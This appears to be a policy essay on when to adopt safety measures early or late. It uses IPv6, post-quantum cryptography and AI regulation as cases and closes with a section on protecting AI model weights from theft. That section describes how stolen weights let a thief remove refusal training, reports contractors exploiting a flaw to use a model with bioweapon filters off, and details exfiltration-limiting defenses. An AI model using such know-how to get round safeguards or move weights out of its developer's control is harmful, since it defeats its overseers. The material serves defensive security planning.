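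Internet routing security has had a similar problem. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The protocol dates from 1989 and originally had no way to check whether an announcement was true. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally drew in much of the world's YouTube traffic with a false announcement, making the site unreachable for many users for about two hours.

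Since the early 2010s, the holder of a block of internet addresses has been able to sign a statement of which network may announce them. Other networks can check these statements and reject announcements that conflict with them. Signing and checking each do little good until the other is common. Signed statements now cover more than half of the routes on the internet. They could spread partly because networks still accept unsigned routes, so nobody had to wait for everyone else. A stricter scheme, BGPsec, has each network along a route add its own signature. It gives full protection only when all of those networks take part, and hardly anyone uses it.

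A government order doesn't guarantee that a fix will be fully adopted on time. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the security engineer Hurst (2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into addresses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and the agencies had guidance and a pilot system to practice on. Nearly seventeen years later, scans by the National Institute of Standards and Technology still find unsigned federal domains. A few unsigned domains wouldn't prove that the order failed, but they do show that some of the work is unfinished. The scans also can't detect whether agencies check the signatures inside their own networks.

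These cases measure delay in years, not money, and they don't prove that the original designers made a mistake. When engineers specified IPv4 in 1981, the network had only a few hundred computers, and longer addresses would have used memory and transmission capacity that were then expensive. Designers of protocols for AI agents have less excuse, since they know what happened to IPv4.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

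Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network, and lets a computer check who signed a message or a software update. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers to solve in practice. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems most commonly used today. NIST has therefore standardized replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different mathematics.

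OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving the US government's priority systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1bn between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. OMB called this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and it excludes national security systems. A significant portion would go to replacing systems that cannot accept a new algorithm, in some cases because the old one is permanently built into the hardware. Every further purchase of such equipment adds to the cost. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

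Waiting also causes a loss that no later spending can undo. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages now, store them, and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption. As Hurst points out, upgrading both ends of a connection next year won't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. OMB lists several obstacles for the eavesdropper: many systems change their keys often, so breaking one key reveals only a little; it's hard to tell which messages are worth keeping; and storage is expensive. But OMB expects these obstacles only to slow a capable adversary.

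Protecting such messages can therefore require starting many years before an attack is possible. Suppose an attack becomes possible in 2036, a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, and switching to new encryption takes four years. Anything the hospital sends under the old encryption after 2026 will become readable before its ten years are up, so the hospital needed to start the switch by 2022.

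Digital signatures, by contrast, can wait until shortly before an attack is possible, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old algorithm. But replacing them takes a long time, because the organizations that issue certificates must switch, and so must the servers and software publishers that use them. The US government's most valuable systems have until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange keys and an extra year, until the end of 2031, to change how they sign, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*.

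An executive order set those deadlines in June 2026. The previous deadline was 2035 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and the shorter schedule may well raise the cost above OMB's estimate. OMB had already found that the program for testing cryptographic products had more work than it could handle.

Encryption may also become vulnerable without a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Even so, both companies are moving their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their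 critical systems will finish earlier. These are still plans, and most organizations have older equipment and fewer engineers.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to hurry. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. This is the same approach as fitting the safety part to new chips first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for faster work on sensitive data and critical systems, but still recommends a measured approach for most users.

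Coordination may be easier here than it was for IPv6. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in backing a faster switch. These companies supply many of the world's browsers, phones and cloud services, so they can update both ends of many connections themselves.

### Making parts replaceable

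The new algorithms may need replacing too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Otto reports that later work by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's chosen standards, though it didn't produce a practical attack. An organization that rushes to build today's best algorithm permanently into its hardware could have to pay for the whole migration twice.

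Security engineers address this problem with crypto-agility, which means designing systems so that their owners can change the algorithm without replacing everything around it. Programs use cryptography through one common interface, so programmers can change the algorithm in one place. Messages carry a label naming the algorithm, so the two sides can agree on one they both support. Devices accept updates and have spare memory and processing power, because post-quantum algorithms often need more of both. The owner keeps an inventory of where each algorithm is used and practices the change before it becomes urgent.

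Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a device's algorithm replaceable adds $10 to the price, and that changing the algorithm later costs $5. If the manufacturer builds the algorithm in permanently, changing it means buying a new device for $500. The extra $10 is worth paying if the chance of needing a change is above about 2 percent, even if the buyer doesn't know which algorithm will fail or when. A second change would cost another $5 with the replaceable algorithm and another $500 with the permanent one.

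Hurst suggests that, before signing a contract, buyers ask the supplier to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its own updates. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyers can still choose another product.

Flexibility also creates risks. If two computers can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may be able to trick them into choosing an old, weak one, so owners must remove the old algorithm as well as add the new one. Hurst makes a similar point about the master certificates that computers use to decide whom to trust. If an attacker can forge certificates under an old master certificate, every computer that still trusts the old one is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement.

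Leaving room to replace a part is also not enough unless the systems around it can keep working during the change. Every IPv4 message begins with a version number, which lets equipment tell IPv4 and IPv6 apart. This did not make the switch to IPv6 easy, because old equipment still could not understand the new addresses.

### Which features predicted a steep rise

| Case | Evidence on the cost of acting late | Must someone alter or replace each unit? | Must other parties change too? |
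|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon heating | About 5.5 times the early cost (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Software errors before delivery | Medians no more than about 3 times as high | No | No |
| Software errors in large systems or after delivery | Up to 137 times (raw data unavailable) | Often | Sometimes |
| IPv6 | About half of Google's users after three decades | Rarely | Yes |
| Post-quantum cryptography | $7.1bn for priority US systems, with no early price to compare | Where the algorithm is fixed in hardware | Yes |

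Late changes were expensive or slow when someone had to physically alter each unit, when much other work had come to depend on the part, or when other parties also had to change. Five cases are too few to measure how much each feature matters, but the mechanism is clear in each case. The length of the delay was a much weaker predictor, since an error could remain in a small program for weeks and still take about ten minutes to fix. A measure's importance also doesn't show how much harder delay will make it, because a serious flaw may need only a one-line correction.

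These cases are a biased sample, because people write about late fixes mainly when they turn out to be expensive. For example, if delay made ten out of 100 measures ten times as expensive and didn't change the cost of the other 90, late measures would cost 1.9 times as much as early ones on average. But if people wrote about eight of the expensive cases and only four of the others, the average among the published cases would be seven times the early cost.

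Repeated citation can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Menzies and colleagues examined a table from an earlier report that cited nine sources for the rising cost of software errors. Only one, Boehm's book, used data from real projects, and four of the entries were fictitious examples. Yet in their small survey of working programmers, the most widely accepted of eleven rules about software was that requirements errors found late cost the most.

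Studies of what people paid for late fixes can also understate the harm of delay, because they leave out some of the worst cases, such as a retrofit that was too expensive to attempt or a secret that an eavesdropper has already copied. The study of 171 projects avoids the bias toward memorable errors better than any other evidence here, because it also counted routine ones. But it covers only errors that someone could still fix before delivery, so it cannot show what happens when a fix comes too late.

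## When waiting is the cheaper choice

Many safety measures cost no more if they are adopted late, and adopting one early can be an expensive mistake. A government that acts before it understands a problem may pay for protection nobody needs, keep useful products off the market, or fund years of work that software could soon do in a month. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives nuclear power as an example. It argues that regulation made reactors too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented.

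The delay formula accounts for such losses by subtracting what planners would save or learn by waiting. But a planner who already favors a measure will be tempted to set those terms to zero. To estimate them honestly, the planner needs to find out how hard a mistaken rule would be to undo, how much of the work later AI could do, and whether the measure would still be effective if adopted late.

### Could the rule itself become locked in?

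Digital recorders worried record companies because every copy sounds as good as the original. The US Congress tried to deal with the problem early by passing the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*. The Act required makers of digital audio recorders to pay artists' organizations a royalty, generally 2 percent of the wholesale price, and to build in a system that blocked copies of copies.

Within a few years, people were copying music on personal computers instead. The recording industry sued Diamond Multimedia for selling the Rio, a portable player that stored songs copied from a computer, without paying the Act's royalty or including its copying control. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), a federal appeals court held that the Rio was a computer peripheral, not a digital audio recorder, and that the Act did not cover computers'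 hard drives. Less than seven years after Congress passed it, the Act applied to stand-alone recorders but not to the machines people were increasingly using to copy music.

Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a case of regulators guessing wrong about a technology, and think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. But two cases they chose can't establish a general rule, and the Act is better evidence that regulators predict badly than that their mistakes are hard to undo. It probably did little damage, because people could buy a different kind of machine. A mistaken rule does more harm if it also covers the alternatives and is hard to change.

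Winter and Bullock argue that regulation is often hard to change. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistake in a statute may stand for years. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can update many details, but the statute itself applies some duties to AI models rather than to the companies that make them. As a result, companies often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one.

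Laws that forbid regulation can also be hard to reverse. In June 2025, members of Congress proposed to stop US states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock argue that if it had passed, Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass a substantial federal law soon afterwards.

The damage from a mistaken rule depends on how long the mistake lasts. In an invented example, a rule has a 30 percent chance of being the wrong one, and two years of study will reveal the right one. Compared with the right rule, a wrong rule costs society $1bn a year and no rule costs $0.5bn a year, so waiting for the study costs $1bn. If an agency can correct a wrong rule within six months of the study's end, acting now is better, with an expected cost of $0.75bn. If the correction needs a new law and takes ten years, the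 expected cost of acting now rises to $3.6bn, and waiting is much better. The two choices have the same expected cost if the correction takes 16 months.

However, a legislature that is slow to correct laws may also be slow to pass them. If it also took ten years after the study to pass its first rule, waiting would cost $6bn, and acting now would again be cheaper. The difficulty of changing laws is therefore a reason to wait only if the government can act promptly once it knows what to do.

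### Building the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and rapidly build the ability to make good ones. They call this strategy radical optionality, and it aims to keep a country's options open. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form that change will take. They also assume that AI's military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that a government needs years to build the capacity for it.

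Under the last assumption, government capacity takes a long time to build. In an emergency, a legislature can pass a law in weeks, but the government needs longer to assemble a team that knows how to test an advanced model, a secure place to do the tests, and officials whom companies trust with their secrets. If the law takes a month and the team takes three years, a government that starts both after an accident will have a law it can't competently enforce for almost three years.

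Winter and Bullock put information powers high on their list. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protect model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

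They also want independent audits, more government testing of models, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. California's new AI law protects these employees only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. A worker in another department who notices a danger may have no protection if the company hasn't broken the law.

Hiring is the hardest part, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the government could call on in an emergency. In a later article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) cites Britain's AI Security Institute as an early success. The institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

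Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this capacity, because even a 5 percent chance of helping with a change this large would justify the cost. This doesn't help a planner with a fixed budget, since the same argument justifies any other measure with a 5 percent chance of helping. The better argument for capacity is that it is useful in many different futures and takes a long time to build.

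Capacity also has to be used before it protects anyone, and officials can keep studying a problem while the harm grows. Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, the if-then commitment, which is a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a government could decide now that stricter security will apply once its testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks without help. The government would still need competent testers to recognize the event, and a badly chosen trigger can become outdated, as some compute thresholds have.

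### Objections to preparing without restricting

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the American writer Adam Thierer, would limit the government's role to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that these supporters are assuming, without saying so, that AI will never become very dangerous. Hardly anyone, they argue, would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI does become that dangerous, they expect an unprepared government to regulate late, harshly and badly, which would hurt AI companies too.

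People who favor precaution object that preparation is too weak. Some want developers to prove that a model is safe before they are licensed to build it. They argue that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that sweeping bans have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so supporters of bans should back capacity in the meantime. But this last point depends on current politics, which a serious accident could change.

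Governments might also misuse what they build. Bullock concedes that, to libertarians, his proposal may look like giving agencies a tool and promising that they won't invent reasons to use it. Worse, a government could use its control over AI to punish opponents and stay in power. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

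They argue that testers, reporting rules and whistleblower protections are much harder to abuse, and they rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. This supervision is a weak safeguard if the officials themselves abuse the power. A planner who shares this worry can still favor sending information to several bodies, or to the public, rather than only to the executive branch.

### Will better AI do the work more cheaply later?

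If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, there is little point in expanding the search by hand today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this example to show that leaving a problem to later AI can be sensible. It then considers the much broader claim that the only problem worth working on now is making superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, pursue the goals we intend. The argument is that if we fail, nothing else will matter, and if we succeed, the AI can solve everything else.

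MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the broader claim because a problem may arise before any AI can solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and any later superintelligence would then belong to that group.

The opportunity to solve a problem can also disappear. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may influence how large their drone armies become. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having it all, so they could agree in advance to share it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree.

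Finally, some solutions take a long time however good the AI is. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and political leaders stay in office for years. Rules on procurement and data make it hard for civil servants in sensitive areas of government to use the best AI models. Even leaders who have access may not trust an AI's advice, or may follow it only when they like it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but these criteria are useful even if progress is much slower. A planner can ask whether AI will be able to do a particular job before someone needs it done, whether the opportunity will still exist once AI can do it, and how much of the time the job takes is spent waiting for people and institutions.

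### How much cheaper engineering has become

Results from 2026 show that some technical work has become much faster. The classification of finite simple groups is a proof that mathematicians have a complete list of these groups, which are basic building blocks in the mathematics of symmetry. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Checking it by computer requires rewriting every step in a formal language. Doing this for just one important part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, took 15 people six years.

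*AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026), a Chinese-language article published on September 3, described a team that had used AI to check four of the main theorems in about seven months. Zhou Yuan, one of the researchers, said that the complete classification was still a long way off. Less than eight weeks later, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) announced that Axiom Math had finished it. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work turned up in the published record. Anthropic reports that its agents took 11 days to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

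Anyone who had hired a large team in 2025 to check the classification by hand would have wasted most of the money. But these projects had an advantage that most safety work lacks. The program Lean checks every step of a formal proof automatically, so nobody has to read 43.1 million lines to know whether the argument is valid. People also did preparatory work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and publishes the initial blueprint given to the agents.

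Ordinary software development shows what happens when people still have to review and release what AI tools produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

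| What the developers produced | Output relative to similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

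For a single stage that combines code (X) with human effort (H), an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula if the two have equal weight (the equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple):

Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, which is also the limit however much code is added. To raise output further, people would have to review more, or AI would have to take over some of the reviewing.

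Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly, so the 30 percent comes from the earlier tools. The data also largely exclude software that companies write for their own use, which would include many safety tools. However, more releases don't necessarily bring more benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major app stores but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

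A planner should therefore break a measure into tasks before deciding to wait for better AI. Waiting makes most sense for technical work that can be checked automatically, such as proving that a program meets its specification. AI can draw up the plans for a building, but workers still have to pour the concrete and install the power supply. Officials also have to approve the spending in a contract, and governments have to agree to the terms of a treaty, even if AI drafts both. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI diplomats might help rivals reach agreements, so negotiation may speed up somewhat. Trust is likely to grow slowly, since it depends partly on a record of good performance.

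A planner can avoid much of the apparent conflict between acting now and waiting for better AI by doing the slow human work first. Suppose a measure needs 12 months of engineering, four of procurement and eight of negotiation, one after another, and AI will make the engineering ten times as fast a year from now. Starting now takes 24 months, and waiting a year before starting anything takes just over 25. But if the procurement and negotiation don't depend on the finished engineering, the planner can do them during that year and leave the engineering until the better AI arrives. The measure is then ready in just over 13 months.

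### Will acting still work later?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for acting against a danger can grow weaker even as waiting brings better evidence that the danger is real. They study AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts in which a small failure can spread widely. Closing borders, for example, can contain a pandemic early on, when officials know little about the disease. By the time they know a lot, it may have spread so far that closing borders achieves very little.

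Kolt and colleagues add that when harm spreads in this way, the cost of delay often multiplies, while the cost of acting early often grows only by addition. Suppose ten companies use an AI agent that may have a dangerous flaw, and the number of companies doubles every month. After six months, 640 companies use it. If the flaw costs each of them $1m, they lose $640m in total. A temporary safeguard at $1m a month would have cost $6m over the same period, so it is worth having if the chance that the flaw is real is more than about 1 percent.

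This example leaves out the useful work the safeguard blocks. If it also blocks $100m of such work, the chance has to be above about 17 percent. The losses from acting early can multiply too, since a rule that stops a new industry from forming also stops whatever that industry would have led to. Critics make this objection to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before a harm is certain and developers may have to prove safety first. Kolt and colleagues reply that early action can pass a cost-benefit test when a danger spreads fast through connected systems. They regard AI in closed settings as less risky. But their evidence comes mostly from analogies with other complex systems, and they leave applications to particular uses of AI for future work.

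Some measures against a danger become less valuable as the danger grows. Efforts to stop a flaw from spreading are most urgent shortly before they stop working, and pointless afterwards. Once nearly every company has an agent with the flaw, the money should go to repairing the damage.

Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct matters most when regulators act on incomplete evidence. Kolt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that regulators might tighten safety standards when early tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. An expiry date on the stricter standards would limit the harm from a false alarm, though officials would need the discipline to let them lapse.

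### A rule for deciding

1. If the measure will stop working before better evidence arrives, and its expected benefit exceeds its full cost, start now in a form that is easy to reverse.
2. If the measure can wait and a mistake would be hard to undo, postpone the restriction. Build the staff, testing and information powers now, and decide in advance what event would bring the restriction into force.
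3. If later AI could do part of the work, postpone only that part, and only if the result will still be ready in time. Start construction, procurement, negotiation and trust-building by their own latest start dates.
4. If the price is stable, little harm will occur in the meantime and there is time to spare, wait, and set a date to look at the decision again.

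## Protecting model weights from theft

Weight security is urgent because a theft can't be undone and the strongest protection takes years to build. But this protection is expensive and slows research, and some companies may never need all of it. Planners therefore have to identify which parts can't wait.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A thief who has a model's weights and enough AI chips can run the model without ever contacting the developer. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it can't disable the stolen copy the way it could disable a stolen password by changing it, and it can't correct the copy's faults or see what the thief is using it for.

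The thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights late in training. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that whoever steals the weights can undo this. The stolen file also doesn't include any filters that run on the developer's servers.

Misuse of a model is much easier to stop when the model stays on its developer's servers than when its weights have been stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The contractors had access for weeks, but Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. It could not have done so if they had taken the weights.

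A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and companies that publish their weights also accept that they can't take them back. The worst case is the theft of a model well ahead of anything the thief could build or download.

Their size makes model weights harder to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 security experts, notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and a thief will struggle to move them unnoticed. A clever training method, by contrast, may fit into a few lines of code. RAND, an American research institute, has published a separate set of security levels for such methods and lists 44 ways to attack them.

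### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale ranks a system by the strongest attackers it can probably stop. The definitions below follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
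| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top of this scale as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1bn. They can also use access that their government has built up over decades. Such an attacker might bribe an engineer, tamper with a cable before delivery, or read secrets from the radio signals that every computer gives off, and a company can't stop all of these attacks with better software.

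### Where the leading companies stand

The best current evidence on security at OpenAI and Anthropic is a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, agreed that neither fully meets it.

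Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But the company's own account of its protection against states is similar. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described skilled insiders and state attackers with previously unknown hacking methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer can stop them. The dispute is therefore about whether these companies can reliably stop criminals, and nobody claims that they have reached SL5.

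Progress seems to have been slow. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that perhaps a few were doing some SL4 work. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that developers advanced at most one level in a year and a half.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, since a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

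### What is hardest to add later

Thiergart and Tzfati's draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025 and includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The first version, from March 2026, deliberately focuses on requirements with long lead times. The table lists these requirements roughly from hardest to easiest to add late.

| Requirement | What a late start involves | Next cheap opportunity |
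|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Replacing the chips | A chip that is still in design |
| Site and shielding | Emptying and rebuilding the halls, or moving | The next building |
| Supply chain checks | Inspecting or replacing installed parts | The next purchase |
| Vetted staff | Screening people who already have access | The next hire |
| Isolated network and limits on outgoing data | Installing some equipment and changing how researchers work | The next set of research tools |

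An AI chip, or accelerator, sits in a server whose ordinary processor gives it instructions. An attacker who takes over that processor may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators that block the server's access to their memory, run only approved code, encrypt what they send to other accelerators, and resist physical tampering.

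Current products offer incomplete protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a secure area in the server's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial designs generally don't try to stop physical attacks. Security also varies among manufacturers. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* noted in April 2026 that Google's own AI chips did not yet support this kind of protection. If a developer runs one model on several makes of chip, the model is only as secure as the least secure chip.

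A chip maker settles a chip's main features years before delivery, and software updates cannot add missing circuits. Once the finished design goes to the factory, a customer can only ask for changes in a later chip. According to the draft, influence over chip makers' plans "cannot be gained retroactively". If a chip takes three years from early design to delivery, a developer that wants it in January 2029 should have approached the maker by January 2026. If it takes two, the deadline is January 2027. Some of the same circuits could also help countries verify agreements about AI, which gives chip makers another reason to include them.

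A developer can partly work around the problem by restricting its chips to a small set of operations that engineers have checked, alone and in combination, for ways to leak data. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, goes further and proposes dedicated hardware to hold the weights. It presents this as a way to make theft much harder, though not as a complete solution.

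The draft adapts American rules for rooms where officials handle top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. It forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and visitors enter through two sets of interlocking doors. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops spies from learning anything from changes in the current. The racks that hold the most valuable models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies.

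In an empty building, contractors can put up the shielding before the pipes and cables go in. Adding it to a working data center is harder because each existing pipe and cable leaves a hole in the barrier. Contractors may have to take out the racks, reroute the cooling and rebuild the walls while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. Some defects can't be fixed on the same site. The owner of a building right beside a public road can't add a guarded strip of land around it, and an owner whose building shares power and cooling with another tenant may not be able to separate them.

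Ordinary construction can be quick, which makes the problem worse because a company can fill a building with chips long before it has decided how secure the building must be. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put its first Memphis data center into service in 122 days by using an empty factory. IAPS says that operators plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers that are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It considers security simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later, though it does not say how many times more adding it later costs.

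**Supply chain.** An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass its other protections. Under the draft, developers keep lists of approved suppliers, extend their security rules to subcontractors, and X-ray or test important parts before using them. Once parts are installed, developers have to take them out of service to examine them, and they can't reconstruct who handled a cable or a cooling unit two years earlier if nobody kept a record. The checks are cheap for parts that haven't arrived yet, so the best time to start is before the next large order.

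The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews the referees of people in the most sensitive jobs. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level.

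A company can introduce staff screening, monitoring and restrictions on later jobs at any time, but it can't quickly apply them to existing employees. Some will fail the screening, and some who would pass will refuse the monitoring or the job restrictions. If one of these people is among the few who understand a critical system, the company needs time to train a replacement. People who left before the rules began have no new obligations.

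At SL5, the company's most sensitive network has no connection to the outside world. This network contains Weight Enclaves, even more isolated areas for the computers that use the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and a physical device limits how much data can leave the enclave.

This limit helps even if nobody detects the attack. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry a two-terabyte model out of a data center in under three minutes. If only 100 kilobytes a second can leave, the same theft takes about 230 days, and the thief must also compete with legitimate traffic for that capacity. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size still needs almost two months.

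A limit as low as 100 kilobytes per second also restricts honest users, because the whole enclave has to share it and it allows only about 17,000 words of plain text each second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights do, so defenders can set stricter limits if they compress the answers first. It also suggests that the strongest model could send very short answers to a weaker one, which would then write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference* describes a different method, which aims to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. All these methods work best if the weights are much larger than the useful output.

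The equipment for such a limit is easy to add late, but working habits are harder to change by then. Researchers who are used to opening a model on any machine build hundreds of tools that assume they can, much as David's typists learned to type on one kind of keyboard. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, written for company security chiefs, argues that waiting until security becomes critical would hurt productivity more, because engineers would then have to accept whatever the company could put together in a hurry.

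### Switching to SL5 within six months

The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and it wants the industry to have this ability by 2028 or 2029. It doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 now. Companies can therefore decide to prepare the buildings, chips and staff, which takes years, before they decide whether to move the weights into the enclaves, cut the outside connections and begin enforcing the stricter rules.

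Separating the decisions lets a company put off the most disruptive part until it knows more, but the company must still recognize the danger at least six months ahead. The draft's main case is a developer that is close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If one were ready in March 2028, OpenAI would have to finish the slow preparations and begin the switch by September 2027. A company that aimed only for the end of the Task Force's range would be more than a year late.

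The switch also can't undo earlier thefts, so a company that relies on this option still needs decent ordinary security in the meantime.

Outside estimates of the lead time are long but imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing RAND's 2024 report, warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said she thought the work had to happen within one or two years and that the industry was already about three years late.

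### RAND's design for a secure site

A company can protect a finished model more easily than one in training. Training needs enormous numbers of chips and constantly changing software, while running a finished model (inference) needs fewer chips and can use software that hardly changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses this difference in its design for purpose-built SL5 facilities.

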